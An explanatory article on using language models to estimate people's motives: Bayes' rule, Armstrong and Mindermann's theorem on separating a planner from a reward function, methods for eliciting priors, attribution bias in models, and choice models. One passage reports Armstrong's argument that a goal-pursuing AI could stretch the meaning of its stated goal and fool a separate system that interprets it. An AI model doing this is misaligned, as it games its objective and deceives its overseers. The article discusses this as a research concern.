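# Combining a language model's guesses about people's motives with evidence from their choices

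## Why a choice alone does not reveal a motive

Motive attribution is a judgement about the goal, preference or trait that explains what someone did. People often make such judgements about colleagues, strangers and characters in novels, and they now also ask language models to make them. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn to predict text from very large amounts of human writing. For example, a user might describe a friend's silence and ask the model what lies behind it.

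Most choices have more than one possible explanation. A man who orders the cheapest dish at a work lunch may be careful with money, but his employer may also pay only up to a fixed sum, or the kitchen may have run out of everything else. The first explanation is dispositional, meaning that it cites the person's traits, tastes or aims. The other two are situational, meaning that they cite the options, constraints, information or pressures the person faced. Attribution bias is a systematic tendency to favour one kind of explanation, most often the dispositional kind, more than the evidence warrants. A language model may have the same bias because it draws on explanations that people have written.

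Researchers have proposed two main ways to counter this. One treats the model's guess as a starting estimate and revises it based on what the person chose. The other changes the prompt so that the model considers the situation before it answers. How far the first method can revise the guess depends on how much a choice reveals about a motive, which is the subject of a theorem.

### Bayes' rule and where the situation enters

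Bayes' rule is the standard rule for changing probabilities when evidence arrives. It starts from a prior, the probabilities that an observer gives to the possible motives before seeing the person's choices. It also needs a choice model, or likelihood, a rule giving the probability of each action under each possible motive. The result is the posterior, the probabilities of the motives once the rule has combined prior and choice model. In words, the posterior probability of a motive is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that someone with that motive would have acted as this person did. In symbols, for a motive g and an observed action a:

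P(g | a) = P(a | g) · P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) · P(g′)

The sum runs over all the motives g′ under consideration and makes the posteriors add up to one.

In a version of the lunch with invented numbers, the observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the man is thrifty. A thrifty diner orders the cheapest of the menu's five dishes 80% of the time, and a diner who ignores price orders it 20% of the time. The man orders the cheapest dish, which raises the probability that he is thrifty to 80%. If the kitchen has only that dish left, both kinds of diner order it with certainty, and the probability stays at 50%. An observer who does not know about the kitchen still uses the five-dish choice model and arrives at 80%, although the order is no evidence of thrift. Circumstances therefore enter the calculation through the choice model, and an observer who leaves them out will commit an attribution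 bias even if the arithmetic is correct.

The choice model also assumes, less visibly, that thrifty people mostly make the thrifty choice. This is a claim about how motives lead to choices, and it is natural to suppose that observing enough people would establish it.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that favoring simpler explanations is not enough to work out what an irrational agent wants from its behavior. They were working on inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from how they behave. Most of its methods assume that people act optimally, or optimally with some random noise. But people err in systematic ways, so they asked what an observer could infer without knowing in advance how rational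 a person is.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R describes numerically what the person wants, giving every combination of state and action a value between −1 and 1. The planner p is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour, so it includes all the person's good sense, blunders and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the person's policy π, which gives the action the person takes in every state of the environment, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy completely, which is far more than any real observer knows. Because the observer can already predict every action, watching the person longer adds nothing. The only remaining task is to split the policy into its planner and its reward function.

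For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof of this theorem is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. The man at lunch might want anything, if his planner orders the cheapest dish whatever he wants.

The same difficulty arises in a less contrived case than that of a planner that ignores what its owner wants. The negative of a planner p, written −p, does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) behave identically in every situation. For example, one diner wants to save money and is good at it, while another wants to spend as much as possible but always makes the choice that least serves that aim. Both order the same meals, so observing their choices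 can't tell us which diner has which motive. When Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2020), put this problem to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, Shah agreed that it holds unless one adds assumptions. He added that a system that learns a planner and a reward function together, with agreement with human behaviour as its only target, produces nonsense.

In a more everyday example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens, which would give him four of a kind. That is improbable, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged the odds from the cards. Perhaps she is attracted to Bob, would like him to win big, and has judged from his manner that he holds the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites,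 and the call fits both. Examining Alice's reasoning process might settle the matter, if one could tell which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner. With a real Alice, one would watch what she does on other occasions, such as when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann grant this, but they point out that interpreting those other choices already requires many assumptions about people.

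Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change any choice, and it is harmless because the order of preferences stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear when the observer watches an optimal agent in enough different environments. The planner ambiguity remains even then, and it can do harm when a machine tries to serve a person by acting on a guessed reward function. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does, its regret (the value it forgoes compared with the best possible behaviour) is at least half of the worst case under some reward function that has not been ruled out.

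The result matters for Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of a policy π given a reward function R. Calculating that probability means averaging over planners p: P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p). Without probabilities for the planners, the sum is undefined, so there is no choice model and Bayes' rule cannot be applied.

### Why preferring the simpler explanation does not help

An obvious objection is that the self-defeating diner seems too perverse and complicated a hypothesis to take seriously. When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a maxim known as Occam's razor. A simplicity prior formalizes this by giving more probability to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can describe. The length of the shortest program that describes a hypothesis is its Kolmogorov complexity.

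Most of the paper goes into showing that this prior fails, and the argument is short. Any program that generates a compatible pair also generates the policy, with one small extra step that applies the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs sit almost exactly at that floor:

- The person wants nothing (the reward is zero everywhere), and the planner just produces the observed policy.
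- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing precisely what they do in each state and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing precisely what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Under the pair in which people are rewarded for doing whatever they do, the man ordered the cheap dish because he wanted to order that dish. This extreme dispositional explanation fits any choice and is uninformative, yet it is among the best explanations under the simplicity prior.

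A sensible account of a person has to include much more. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner would have to include the size of this effect, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. It would also need the same details for every other bias.

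This part of the argument is weaker than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. The proof assumes a language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that the reasonable pair is complex remains a conjecture, since a formal definition of "reasonable" would already solve the problem. The case of the opposite reward function does not depend on this conjecture, because turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) adds only two minus signs. Any simplicity prior that finds the right pair will therefore rate (−p, −R) about as highly. Armstrong and Mindermann also tried measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, and limits on the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone. None of these removed the difficulty.

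### Normative assumptions

Yet people judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and cannot be learned from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct. The word "normative" points to David Hume's argument that no statement of what is yields a statement of what ought to be without a further premise. In Bayes' rule, a normative assumption adjusts the prior over planner-reward pairs. For example, assuming that people seldom aim to defeat themselves makes the self-defeating diner unlikely.

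One objection is that the missing information is ordinary fact. Natural selection produced human beings, so an observer could expect their goals to track survival and reproduction and their decision-making to be efficient in the environment where it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a similar idea, but they judged it extremely difficult to carry out and rejected its premise that human goals are roughly evolution's goals.

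Armstrong then looked for usable assumptions in what people say about themselves. Someone who regrets a choice is in effect reporting that their planner failed to choose what their reward function favoured, so an observer might assume that expressions of regret are accurate. The essay *Normative assumptions* also considers going beyond regret and simply asking people what they want, but argues that their opinions are unreliable evidence of their values because people lie, mislead and hold inconsistent views.

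People do not all make the same assumptions when they infer motives from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite 1974 work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose participants disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. The way someone's behaviour is split into a planner and a reward function therefore depends partly on who does the splitting, including their culture and how the question was presented to them.

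### Armstrong's proposal: take the assumptions from a language model

On 2 January 2023 Armstrong suggested language models as a new source for the missing assumptions. Human writing is full of judgements about what people want and when they are being foolish. A model trained on this writing has learned the assumptions behind those judgements, and a prompt can bring them out.

Armstrong's test came from an objection by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who doubted that the theorem mattered in practice. In 1997 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov had been trying to lose and had failed. Armstrong agreed about that game, but when playing his young daughter he had sometimes tried to lose, to encourage her, and won anyway. The same moves can serve opposite aims, so to judge which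 aim is more likely, an observer also has to learn about the setting, such as whether the game is a public match with $700,000 at stake or one played at home for Monopoly money.

Armstrong gave the two cases to GPT-3, which OpenAI first released in 2020. Its answer for the match against the computer was that Kasparov definitely wanted to win, because of his passion for chess, the money and the prestige. Its answer for the game against the daughter was that nobody could be certain, but that he probably cared more about her enjoyment than about winning. Armstrong also described himself shouting insults at people and asked whether he seemed to want to help them. GPT-3's first answer was no. When he pressed further, its answer was that this depended on whether they had done something wrong.

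This evidence is thin and old. Armstrong picked a few cases whose answers are obvious to a human reader, did not score the results, and used a model that later ones have far surpassed. The model could also have recalled the Deep Blue answer, since the internet has a great deal of commentary on Kasparov and Deep Blue. The daughter answer is more informative, because changing only the setting changed the motive the model gave. A reader who repeated the prompts found that a later version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had tuned with human ratings of its answers, gave the same sensible replies, while the original version gave a wide range of inventive and useless ones. Some of the assumptions Armstrong thought the model had absorbed from text may therefore have come from the raters, or at least have needed their ratings to show up in its answers.

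Armstrong had two reservations. The first is about symbol grounding, the link between words and the things they stand for. A model may use the phrase "human flourishing" perfectly in text and still not mean by it what people mean. The second is about extrapolation. Nobody has a definition of flourishing that covers every future situation, so a system would have to extend the concept as people would. One reader thought the grounding worry was exaggerated because the patterns of language follow the patterns of the world. Armstrong replied that a system pursuing a goal stated in words has an incentive to stretch the words until the goal becomes easy. The reader countered that this could happen only if the system pursuing the goal controlled the system interpreting it. Armstrong answered that the first system could still fool the second even if they were separate.

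For motive attribution, the grounding problem starts earlier, with the description. GPT-3 received only a few sentences about Kasparov's play, and someone had already decided which circumstances to mention. If Armstrong had left out the daughter, GPT-3 could not have recovered that detail, however much it had learned about people.

### Reading off a goal, or predicting the act and working backwards

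Two different ways to use a language model came up in the discussion of the proposal. Armstrong's was to describe the act and the setting to the model and ask what the person wanted. He imagined a series of questions, in which the model would also suggest how to check its guess and what further information would help.

One reader had understood him to mean inversion, in which the model predicts what a person with a given goal would do, and the observer works backwards from the person's actual behaviour to the goals that would have produced it. The observer might then train a new system to pursue those goals better than the person can. The reader argued that a model should be better at predicting behaviour than at inferring goals, because behaviour is easier to describe. Sentences of the form "she did this, therefore she wanted that" are rare in the training text and often wrong or incomplete,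 because goals are hard to put into words. The reader also listed open problems. Goals in plain language suit the model but are awkward for a system that needs a number to maximise. True human goals may be unlike anything in the text. It was unclear how to run the inversion in practice, and several goals may explain the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that more varied behaviour alone cannot deal with this last problem, although he thought it could. Inversion is possible because the forward prediction, which assigns a probability to each act under each goal, includes an assumption about how people turn goals into acts. Direct reading produces P(g | a) in a single step, without separating the prior from the choice model. Inversion takes P(a | g) from the language model and P(g) from the same model or elsewhere, then combines them explicitly using Bayes' rule. An observer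 who distrusts the result can then check whether the prior gave thrift too high a probability or the choice model left out the empty kitchen.

Both routes, however, draw on the same writing, which contains people's mistakes about each other as well as their good sense. Experiments have found attribution biases in language models' answers. A model can keep an observer from concluding that a diner is acting against his own aims and still be too quick to call the man at lunch a miser. If the assumptions used to interpret his choices come from the same source as that bias, it is unclear how much his choices can correct it.

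## Drawing a prior over motives from a language model

To apply Bayes' rule to the man at lunch, an observer needs a probability for each motive before he orders. A language model instead turns a prompt into probabilities for the next piece of text, and researchers have several ways of converting these into a prior.

Whichever method an observer uses, the prompt should describe the person and the setting but leave out the act. Armstrong's prompts to GPT-3 included the act, so the answers were already posteriors. An observer who uses such an answer as a prior and then updates on the act counts the same evidence twice. In the lunch example, an observer who started from the 80% probability of thrift and updated again on the same cheap dish would arrive at 94%.

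### Asking for motives and their probabilities

The simplest method is for the observer to describe the diner to the model and ask for perhaps five things he might want from the meal, with a probability for each. The replies often need correcting. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) uses this method for survey questions, such as how much people trust vaccines. Its procedure collects three complete distributions from the model, rescales any that do not add up to one, discards invalid replies and averages the rest.

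This method gives a prior probability of zero to every motive that the model doesn't list, and no later choice can raise that probability.

The stated probabilities also tend to be extreme. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 model configurations, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model gave the probability of a statement about an everyday scene, and in separate queries gave it again with one new sentence added. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of answers at the very ends of the scale fell in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. This matters for a prior because evidence in favour of a motive can't raise its probability if it starts at 100%.

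With the five-estimate format, the new sentence moved some models' probabilities by up to 13.7 points less than when they gave one estimate, although in the best case there was no reduction. Jhang does not claim that either amount of movement is correct, because the dataset records only whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability.

### Counting answers and reading token probabilities

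Another method is to ask the model many times for the single most likely motive and count how often it gives each one. The answers vary because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* describes one version that asks the same question five times and another that uses five paraphrases of it.

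A small sample of answers can miss rare motives. A motive that the model would name 5% of the time has a 77% chance of being absent from five answers and a 36% chance of being absent from twenty. If the answers are in free text, someone also has to decide whether "he is frugal" and "he is saving for a holiday" are the same motive.

The observer can avoid counting by labelling the motives A, B, C and D and reading the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next token. This takes one query, but not every provider reveals these probabilities. The probabilities also measure how likely the model is to produce a letter, which may differ from the probability it would state for the motive. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, demonstrated this difference by giving a model the bias of a coin and asking it to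 simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the bias in the prompt. The results were much closer to it when the model stated the distribution in words or wrote out 30 flips in a row.

Meister and colleagues then compared the methods on human data. Five models estimated how groups such as Democrats or women had answered questions about politics, global issues and books they might read. The estimates were scored by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and real shares. Zero is a perfect match. GPT-4's stated distributions had a distance of 0.229, and its strings of 30 answers had 0.278. Its raw token probabilities had 0.550, worse than the 0.363 from treating all answers as equally likely. Rescaling the token probabilities reduced their distance to 0.273.

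Stated and sampled probabilities therefore disagree, by an amount that depends on the model. For GPT-3.5, strings of answers were 9% further from the human data than stated distributions were, and for Anthropic's Opus they were 44% further. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because even 30 draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115.

Newer work supports these 2024 results. On nine tasks from behavioural science, *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that stated distributions tended to be closer to human data than distributions built from many simulated individuals. Models that did well under one method also tended to do well under the other. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared stated distributions with sampling in 120 settings. Stated distributions better captured how far people disagreed, while sampling better predicted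 the majority's answer. A prior has to represent the less likely motives as well as the most likely one, so this result favours stated probabilities.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 argument by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy that reading probabilities directly from a model is more faithful than asking the model to state them. Which method is better depends partly on the purpose. If an observer wants to know how common thrift is among people like the diner, they can compare both methods against human data, as Meister and colleagues did. If they want to know what the model assumes when a user simply asks why the man ordered the cheap dish, the probabilities the model states may not be the ones it uses to answer.

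### Iterated in-context learning

Iterated in-context learning tries to recover the assumptions behind a model's ordinary answers. "In-context" means that the model's weights stay fixed and all new information comes through the prompt. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted the method from psychology experiments in which each answer supplies the evidence for the next question. They illustrate it with men's lifespans:

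1. The prompt gives the current age of a random man, say 20, and asks what age he will reach. The model answers 65.
2. A computer draws a new current age at random between 1 and 65, and gets 51.
3. The prompt asks the same question about a 51-year-old. The model answers 78, the computer draws 32 from the range 1 to 78, and the model's next answer is 89.
4. This continues until the distribution of answers stops changing.

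The final distribution is the model's prior if the model samples from its posterior, instead of always giving its best guess, and the computer draws ages from the same likelihood that the model assumes. Suppose the lifespans h in the chain already follow the model's prior, p(h). Drawing a current age d from p(d | h) for each lifespan produces pairs that follow the joint distribution p(d, h). If the model then samples new lifespans from its posterior, p(h | d), they also follow p(h). A round therefore leaves the prior unchanged, and repeated rounds approach it from any reasonable starting point.

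Zhu and Griffiths chose quantities for which psychologists had already measured human priors: how strongly a cause produces or prevents an effect, the proportion of heads from a coin, and six everyday quantities, including film takings, the length of poems and the baking time of cakes. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity, using a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. To get quick, intuitive answers, they told the model to reply with only a single value. They estimated that the chains settled after between 1 and 11 rounds.

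GPT-4's priors looked similar to people's, although Zhu and Griffiths could compare them only by eye because the human data existed only as published graphs. The clearest difference was in the reigns of pharaohs. People overestimate these because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's estimates were more accurate. For three events with no known human prior, GPT-4's median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

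A more demanding check is whether the recovered prior predicts the model's other answers. Zhu and Griffiths collected new judgements about causes from GPT-4 and tried to reproduce them using Bayes' rule with different priors. The recovered prior did only slightly better than a uniform prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely. For causes that produce an effect, the recovered prior's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgements, against 0.85 for the uniform prior. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error.

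The coin result is doubtful for another reason. Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's prior was concentrated near all heads and all tails, which would be an odd belief about coins. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that a model with no such belief can produce the same pattern. If the model repeats the proportion it has seen, 7 heads in 10 flips leads to a prediction of 70%. The next 10 simulated flips vary by chance, so the proportion drifts from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10 heads, where it stays. A chain that starts at 7 heads will end at all heads 70% of the time and at all tails 30% of the time, whatever the model's prior.

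Cui and Yu varied the starting value, since a chain that reveals a real prior should reach the same distribution from any start. With coins, GPT-4o mini's final distribution depended on the start. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached a stable distribution, but none of these distributions had the two peaks at the extremes. With lifespans, every model settled on similar distributions from different starts. Cui and Yu did not test the model that Zhu and Griffiths had used, but the results suggest that the lifespan prior is real and the coin prior may be an artefact.

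Neither pair of researchers tried the method on motives, where the second condition is harder to meet. A computer can draw a man's current age by assuming, reasonably, that one might meet him at any point in his life. To run a chain on motives, the computer would need a choice model to draw an act for each motive the language model guessed.

Suppose the language model has the prior and choice model from the lunch example, in which thrift has a 50% probability and a diner who ignores price has a 20% chance of ordering the cheapest dish. If the computer draws orders using the same figures, thrift will make up 50% of the chain's answers, matching the prior. If the computer instead uses a 50% chance for diners who ignore price, thrift's share will settle at 61%. The extra 11 points come from the difference between the two choice models, but you can't tell this from the chain's output.

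### Testing an elicited prior on data

A prior is useful if it leads to better conclusions once data arrive. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, tested this in medicine, using models that predict an illness from a weighted sum of a patient's measurements. They asked a language model for its best guess at each weight and how uncertain that guess was. To limit the influence of any one wording, they used 100 differently worded prompts and combined the answers. They then updated this prior with patient data using Bayes' rule.

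The elicited priors generally gave more accurate predictions than an uninformative prior, especially when there were few patient records. The most convincing evidence comes from a private dataset on urinary tract infections in people with dementia, which the language models could not have seen in training. On it, the elicited prior reached peak accuracy with about 15 labelled examples, 220 days earlier in the study than the uninformative one. The benefit depended on the model. For heart disease, GPT-3.5 Turbo's prior was no better than the uninformative one, but those of GPT-4 Turbo and a version of DeepSeek-R1 were considerably better.

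Capstick and colleagues also checked whether a model uses the prior it states. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make predictions for invented patients and worked out which weights would have produced those predictions. These implicit weights differed from the stated ones by 0.15 to 0.39 across five medical datasets, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (maximum difference). The implicit weights were often close to zero, so the stated prior contained knowledge that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not apply in its predictions. When they added real data to the prompt, the model's answers changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires for diabetes but not for heart disease.

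This supports doing the Bayesian calculation outside the model. It also means that when a model states a sensible prior over motives, that is weak evidence about how it explains people's behaviour when a user asks directly. The medical results may not carry over to motives, because patient records eventually show whether someone had an infection, but there is rarely a comparable record of why someone ordered a dish.

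### Wording and the choice of model

Huang and colleagues measured how much the probabilities a language model states depend on the question and the model. They asked nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to divide probability among 300 American airports that a described traveller might fly to. When they repeated the same question to one model, the most likely destinations soon stabilised. For changes to the question or the model, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Adding a description of the traveller produced a divergence of 0.13, changing the traveller's age produced 0.33, and switching between Llama models of different sizes produced 0.36 to 0.50. The two largest Llama models agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of travellers.

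Some of these shifts are reasonable, since older and younger people do travel to different places. Paraphrasing the question or reordering the airports had modest effects. The disagreement between models is more worrying because they received the same information. Huang and colleagues did not compare any of the distributions with real travellers, so we cannot tell from their results which model was closest. Even if a model gives the same prior consistently, that prior may be wrong, and another model may consistently give a very different one.

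Small changes in wording can also alter how much weight a model gives to a fact about the person. Jhang introduced the same new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of the 15 configurations, the models' probabilities moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less with the second wording. Giving hearsay less weight is sensible, but in many configurations the second wording also made the probabilities move in the wrong direction more often, which discounting the source does not explain. An observer who writes that a colleague called the diner stingy may therefore get a different prior from one who writes that the diner is stingy, for reasons that are only partly sound.

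### What the prior inherits

Motive priors may also reflect how people habitually explain behavior in writing. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) studied these habits by describing a person's success or failure and asking a model to choose among four causes. For example, a prompt might state that Wei, who is Chinese, won a national mathematics competition. Two of the causes, effort and ability, are internal, or roughly dispositional, and the other two, task difficulty and luck, are external, or situational. The 140,000 prompts varied in the outcome, the area of life, and the person's gender, race, religion and nationality.

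Their score adds the probabilities that the model gives to effort and ability, then subtracts those it gives to difficulty and luck. A positive score means a preference for internal causes. Measures based on the probabilities of answer options performed worst in the tests by Meister and colleagues, so the size of a score may be unreliable. A difference between two groups under the same prompt still shows that the model responds to identity.

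The main experiments used Aya Expanse 8B, Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all well behind the strongest current models. Aya mostly attributed outcomes to difficulty and luck, while the other two chose effort most often. When a prompt described one person, the largest differences were between men and women. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups. The models tended to attribute the failures of Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people to internal causes. When two people had the same outcome, Qwen was especially likely to attribute an East Asian person's success to external causes, and all three models shifted towards internal causes for failure.

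Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups receive less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are less uniform. White men received mostly external explanations, and in paired comparisons the models attributed White people's failures more to internal causes, which Raj and colleagues acknowledge runs against real-world differences in power. Many of their significance tests also compare one group's score only with zero, which does not establish that two groups differ.

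Raj and colleagues compared Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The smaller models favoured luck and difficulty, and the largest favoured effort and ability. This happened for race, religion and nationality alike. If the trend continued, priors drawn from larger models would be more dispositional, but three models are too few to establish it. The models also come from different releases (Llama 3.2, 3.1 and 3.3), so size may not be the only difference between them. In the main results, models generally credited success to internal causes and failure to external ones, but in the size comparison the 70-billion model did the opposite.

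Llama 3.3 70B's answers were fairly stable when Raj and colleagues changed "X, a [identity]" to "X, who is [identity]". The rate at which it chose the same cause under both wordings was usually about 90%, and was lowest for African people in sport, at 80%.

The study measures how models explain described outcomes, not what they infer from a real person's choices. Winning a competition is not a choice, and effort is not a motive in the way that wanting to save money is. The four options also exclude other explanations, such as that someone won no prize because she never entered. The prompts omit how hard the task was and how much the person prepared, so they do not determine a correct answer, and this evidence alone does not show that a general preference for effort is an attribution bias. The differences between groups are easier to criticise, because the prompts changed the person's identity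 and gave no other reason to explain the outcome differently.

If a prior over motives inherited such a difference, the same choice would lead to different conclusions about different people. Suppose a model gave thrift a probability of 50% for one diner and 70% for another whose description differed only in the name. After both ordered the cheapest dish, the probabilities would rise to 80% and 90%.

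Capstick and colleagues suggest using an uninformative prior for anything sensitive to unwanted bias, or using the data to choose between the uninformative prior and the elicited one. An observer could give the listed motives equal probabilities, or remove the name and group from the description before asking the model. Removing them would prevent the model from treating the two diners differently, but would not affect any tendency to favor dispositional explanations for everyone.

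## How a choice model turns an action into evidence

In the lunch example, the choice model consisted of two invented probabilities, an 80% chance that a thrifty diner orders the cheapest dish and a 20% chance that a diner who ignores price does. An observer can get such probabilities from a formula, a planning program or a language model.

### The Boltzmann rule

The most common formula comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. Researchers call it the Luce rule or the Boltzmann rule, because a distribution in physics has the same form. It gives each option j a utility U(j), a number for how much the person values it. The probability that the person picks option j is

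P(j) = exp(β · U(j)) / Σ exp(β · U(k))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum runs over all the person's options k. The person usually picks the option they value most but sometimes picks another. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably they choose the best option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, whatever the person wants, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain.

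Suppose a man chooses between tea and coffee, and his utilities for them differ by 1. He picks the drink he prefers with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3. An observer who sees him take tea can compare the hypothesis that he values tea one unit more than coffee with the hypothesis that he values coffee one unit more than tea. At β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.73 and 0.27, so his choice favours the tea preference by about 2.7 to 1. At β = 3, the ratio is about 20 to 1. An observer who started with even odds would end up 73% sure that he prefers tea at β = 1 and 95% sure at β = 3.

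The lunch figures fit the same rule. With five dishes on the menu, a diner who ignores price picks each one 20% of the time. A thrifty diner who is indifferent among the other four picks the cheapest dish 80% of the time if β times that dish's extra utility is about 2.8. The observer can represent the empty kitchen by leaving only one option, and can represent an employer's spending limit by lowering the utility of expensive dishes.

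Only the product of β and utility affects the predictions. Doubling β and halving every utility leaves them unchanged, so no number of choices can reveal the scale of either, and the observer has to fix one scale to interpret the other. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, met a similar problem when they fitted a richer version of the rule to choices between gambles. When every outcome was a loss, they could not separate β from loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses, so they estimated separate βs for gains and losses.

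### Assuming too much or too little rationality

Suppose the tea drinker's true β is 1 but the observer assumes 3. He takes the drink he likes less 27% of the time, and one such choice makes the observer 95% sure of the wrong preference. The error grows with further choices. After two cups of tea, the odds in favour of the tea preference should be 7.4 to 1, but the observer puts them at 403 to 1.

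Overrating rationality can also override a good prior. If an old colleague is 90% sure that the man prefers coffee, one cup of tea should raise the probability that he prefers tea from 10% to 23%. With β = 3, it rises to 69%. A high β makes choices against preference improbable, so the observer mistakes choices made from haste, habit or a slip of the hand for signs of preference. A choice model can therefore introduce a bias towards dispositional explanations even when the prior has none.

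If β is too low, the observer makes the opposite mistake and stays too close to the prior after seeing the person's choices. When the prior came from a language model and has an attribution bias, a low β makes that bias last longer.

### Likelihoods from a planning algorithm

Often a single action makes sense only as part of a plan. To apply the Boltzmann rule to a step in a plan, the observer needs to know how useful the step is for each possible goal, which a planning algorithm can calculate. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses this version:

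P(a | b, g) = exp(−β · Q(a, b, g)) / Σ exp(−β · Q(a′, b, g))

Q is the estimated cost of the best plan for reaching goal g if the person takes action a in situation b. The minus sign makes actions with lower-cost plans more likely. Here b is the situation the person believes they are in, which may differ from the real one. For example, if the printer has been moved since yesterday, a woman who walks to its old spot probably still wants to print something.

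If the printer is five steps to her left and the kitchen five steps to her right, a step left keeps her total trip to the printer at 5 steps, while a step right raises it to 7. At β = 1 she steps left with probability 0.88 if she wants the printer and 0.12 if she wants the kitchen. One step left therefore favours the printer by about 7.4 to 1. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) computes such totals with general-purpose planning programs, so nobody has to write a new planner for each setting. These programs read a description of the available actions and goals in a standard language called PDDL.

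The formula places the randomness in each step. The person knows the best plan but sometimes fails to follow it. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, argue that people more often fail because planning is hard. Their choice model has the following steps:

1. The agent draws a random search budget, which limits how many future states it can explore.
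2. It searches for a route to its goal, usually but not always exploring the most promising states first.
3. When the search ends, it follows the partial plan it has found.
4. It plans again when the partial plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

The difference matters when someone backtracks. In one test setting, an agent collects keys to open doors in a maze and reach one of three coloured gems. In one run, the agent wanted the blue gem, picked up one key, and had to go back for a second. Human observers first suspected that it wanted the yellow gem, then switched to blue when it turned round. The planning model's estimates shifted in the same way. A Boltzmann model with noise in each action kept giving the yellow gem a high probability, because it treats walking back as a fairly likely random error.

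Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the goals in ten such runs, six of which contained detours or failures. The planning model's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. This small pilot study measured only agreement with other observers. The researchers also tested whether the planning model found the right goal when five volunteers controlled the agent. After three quarters of the actions, the goal it rated most probable was correct 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a task of spelling words with blocks. Random guessing would be correct 33% and 20% of the time.

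Because the planning model puts the randomness in the plan, a few actions can be strong evidence for a goal. This helps if people plan the way the model assumes. When artificial agents in the block task used a cruder method of estimating their distance from the goal than the model assumed, the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of such losses to the agents' more random behaviour, which is hard for any observer to interpret.

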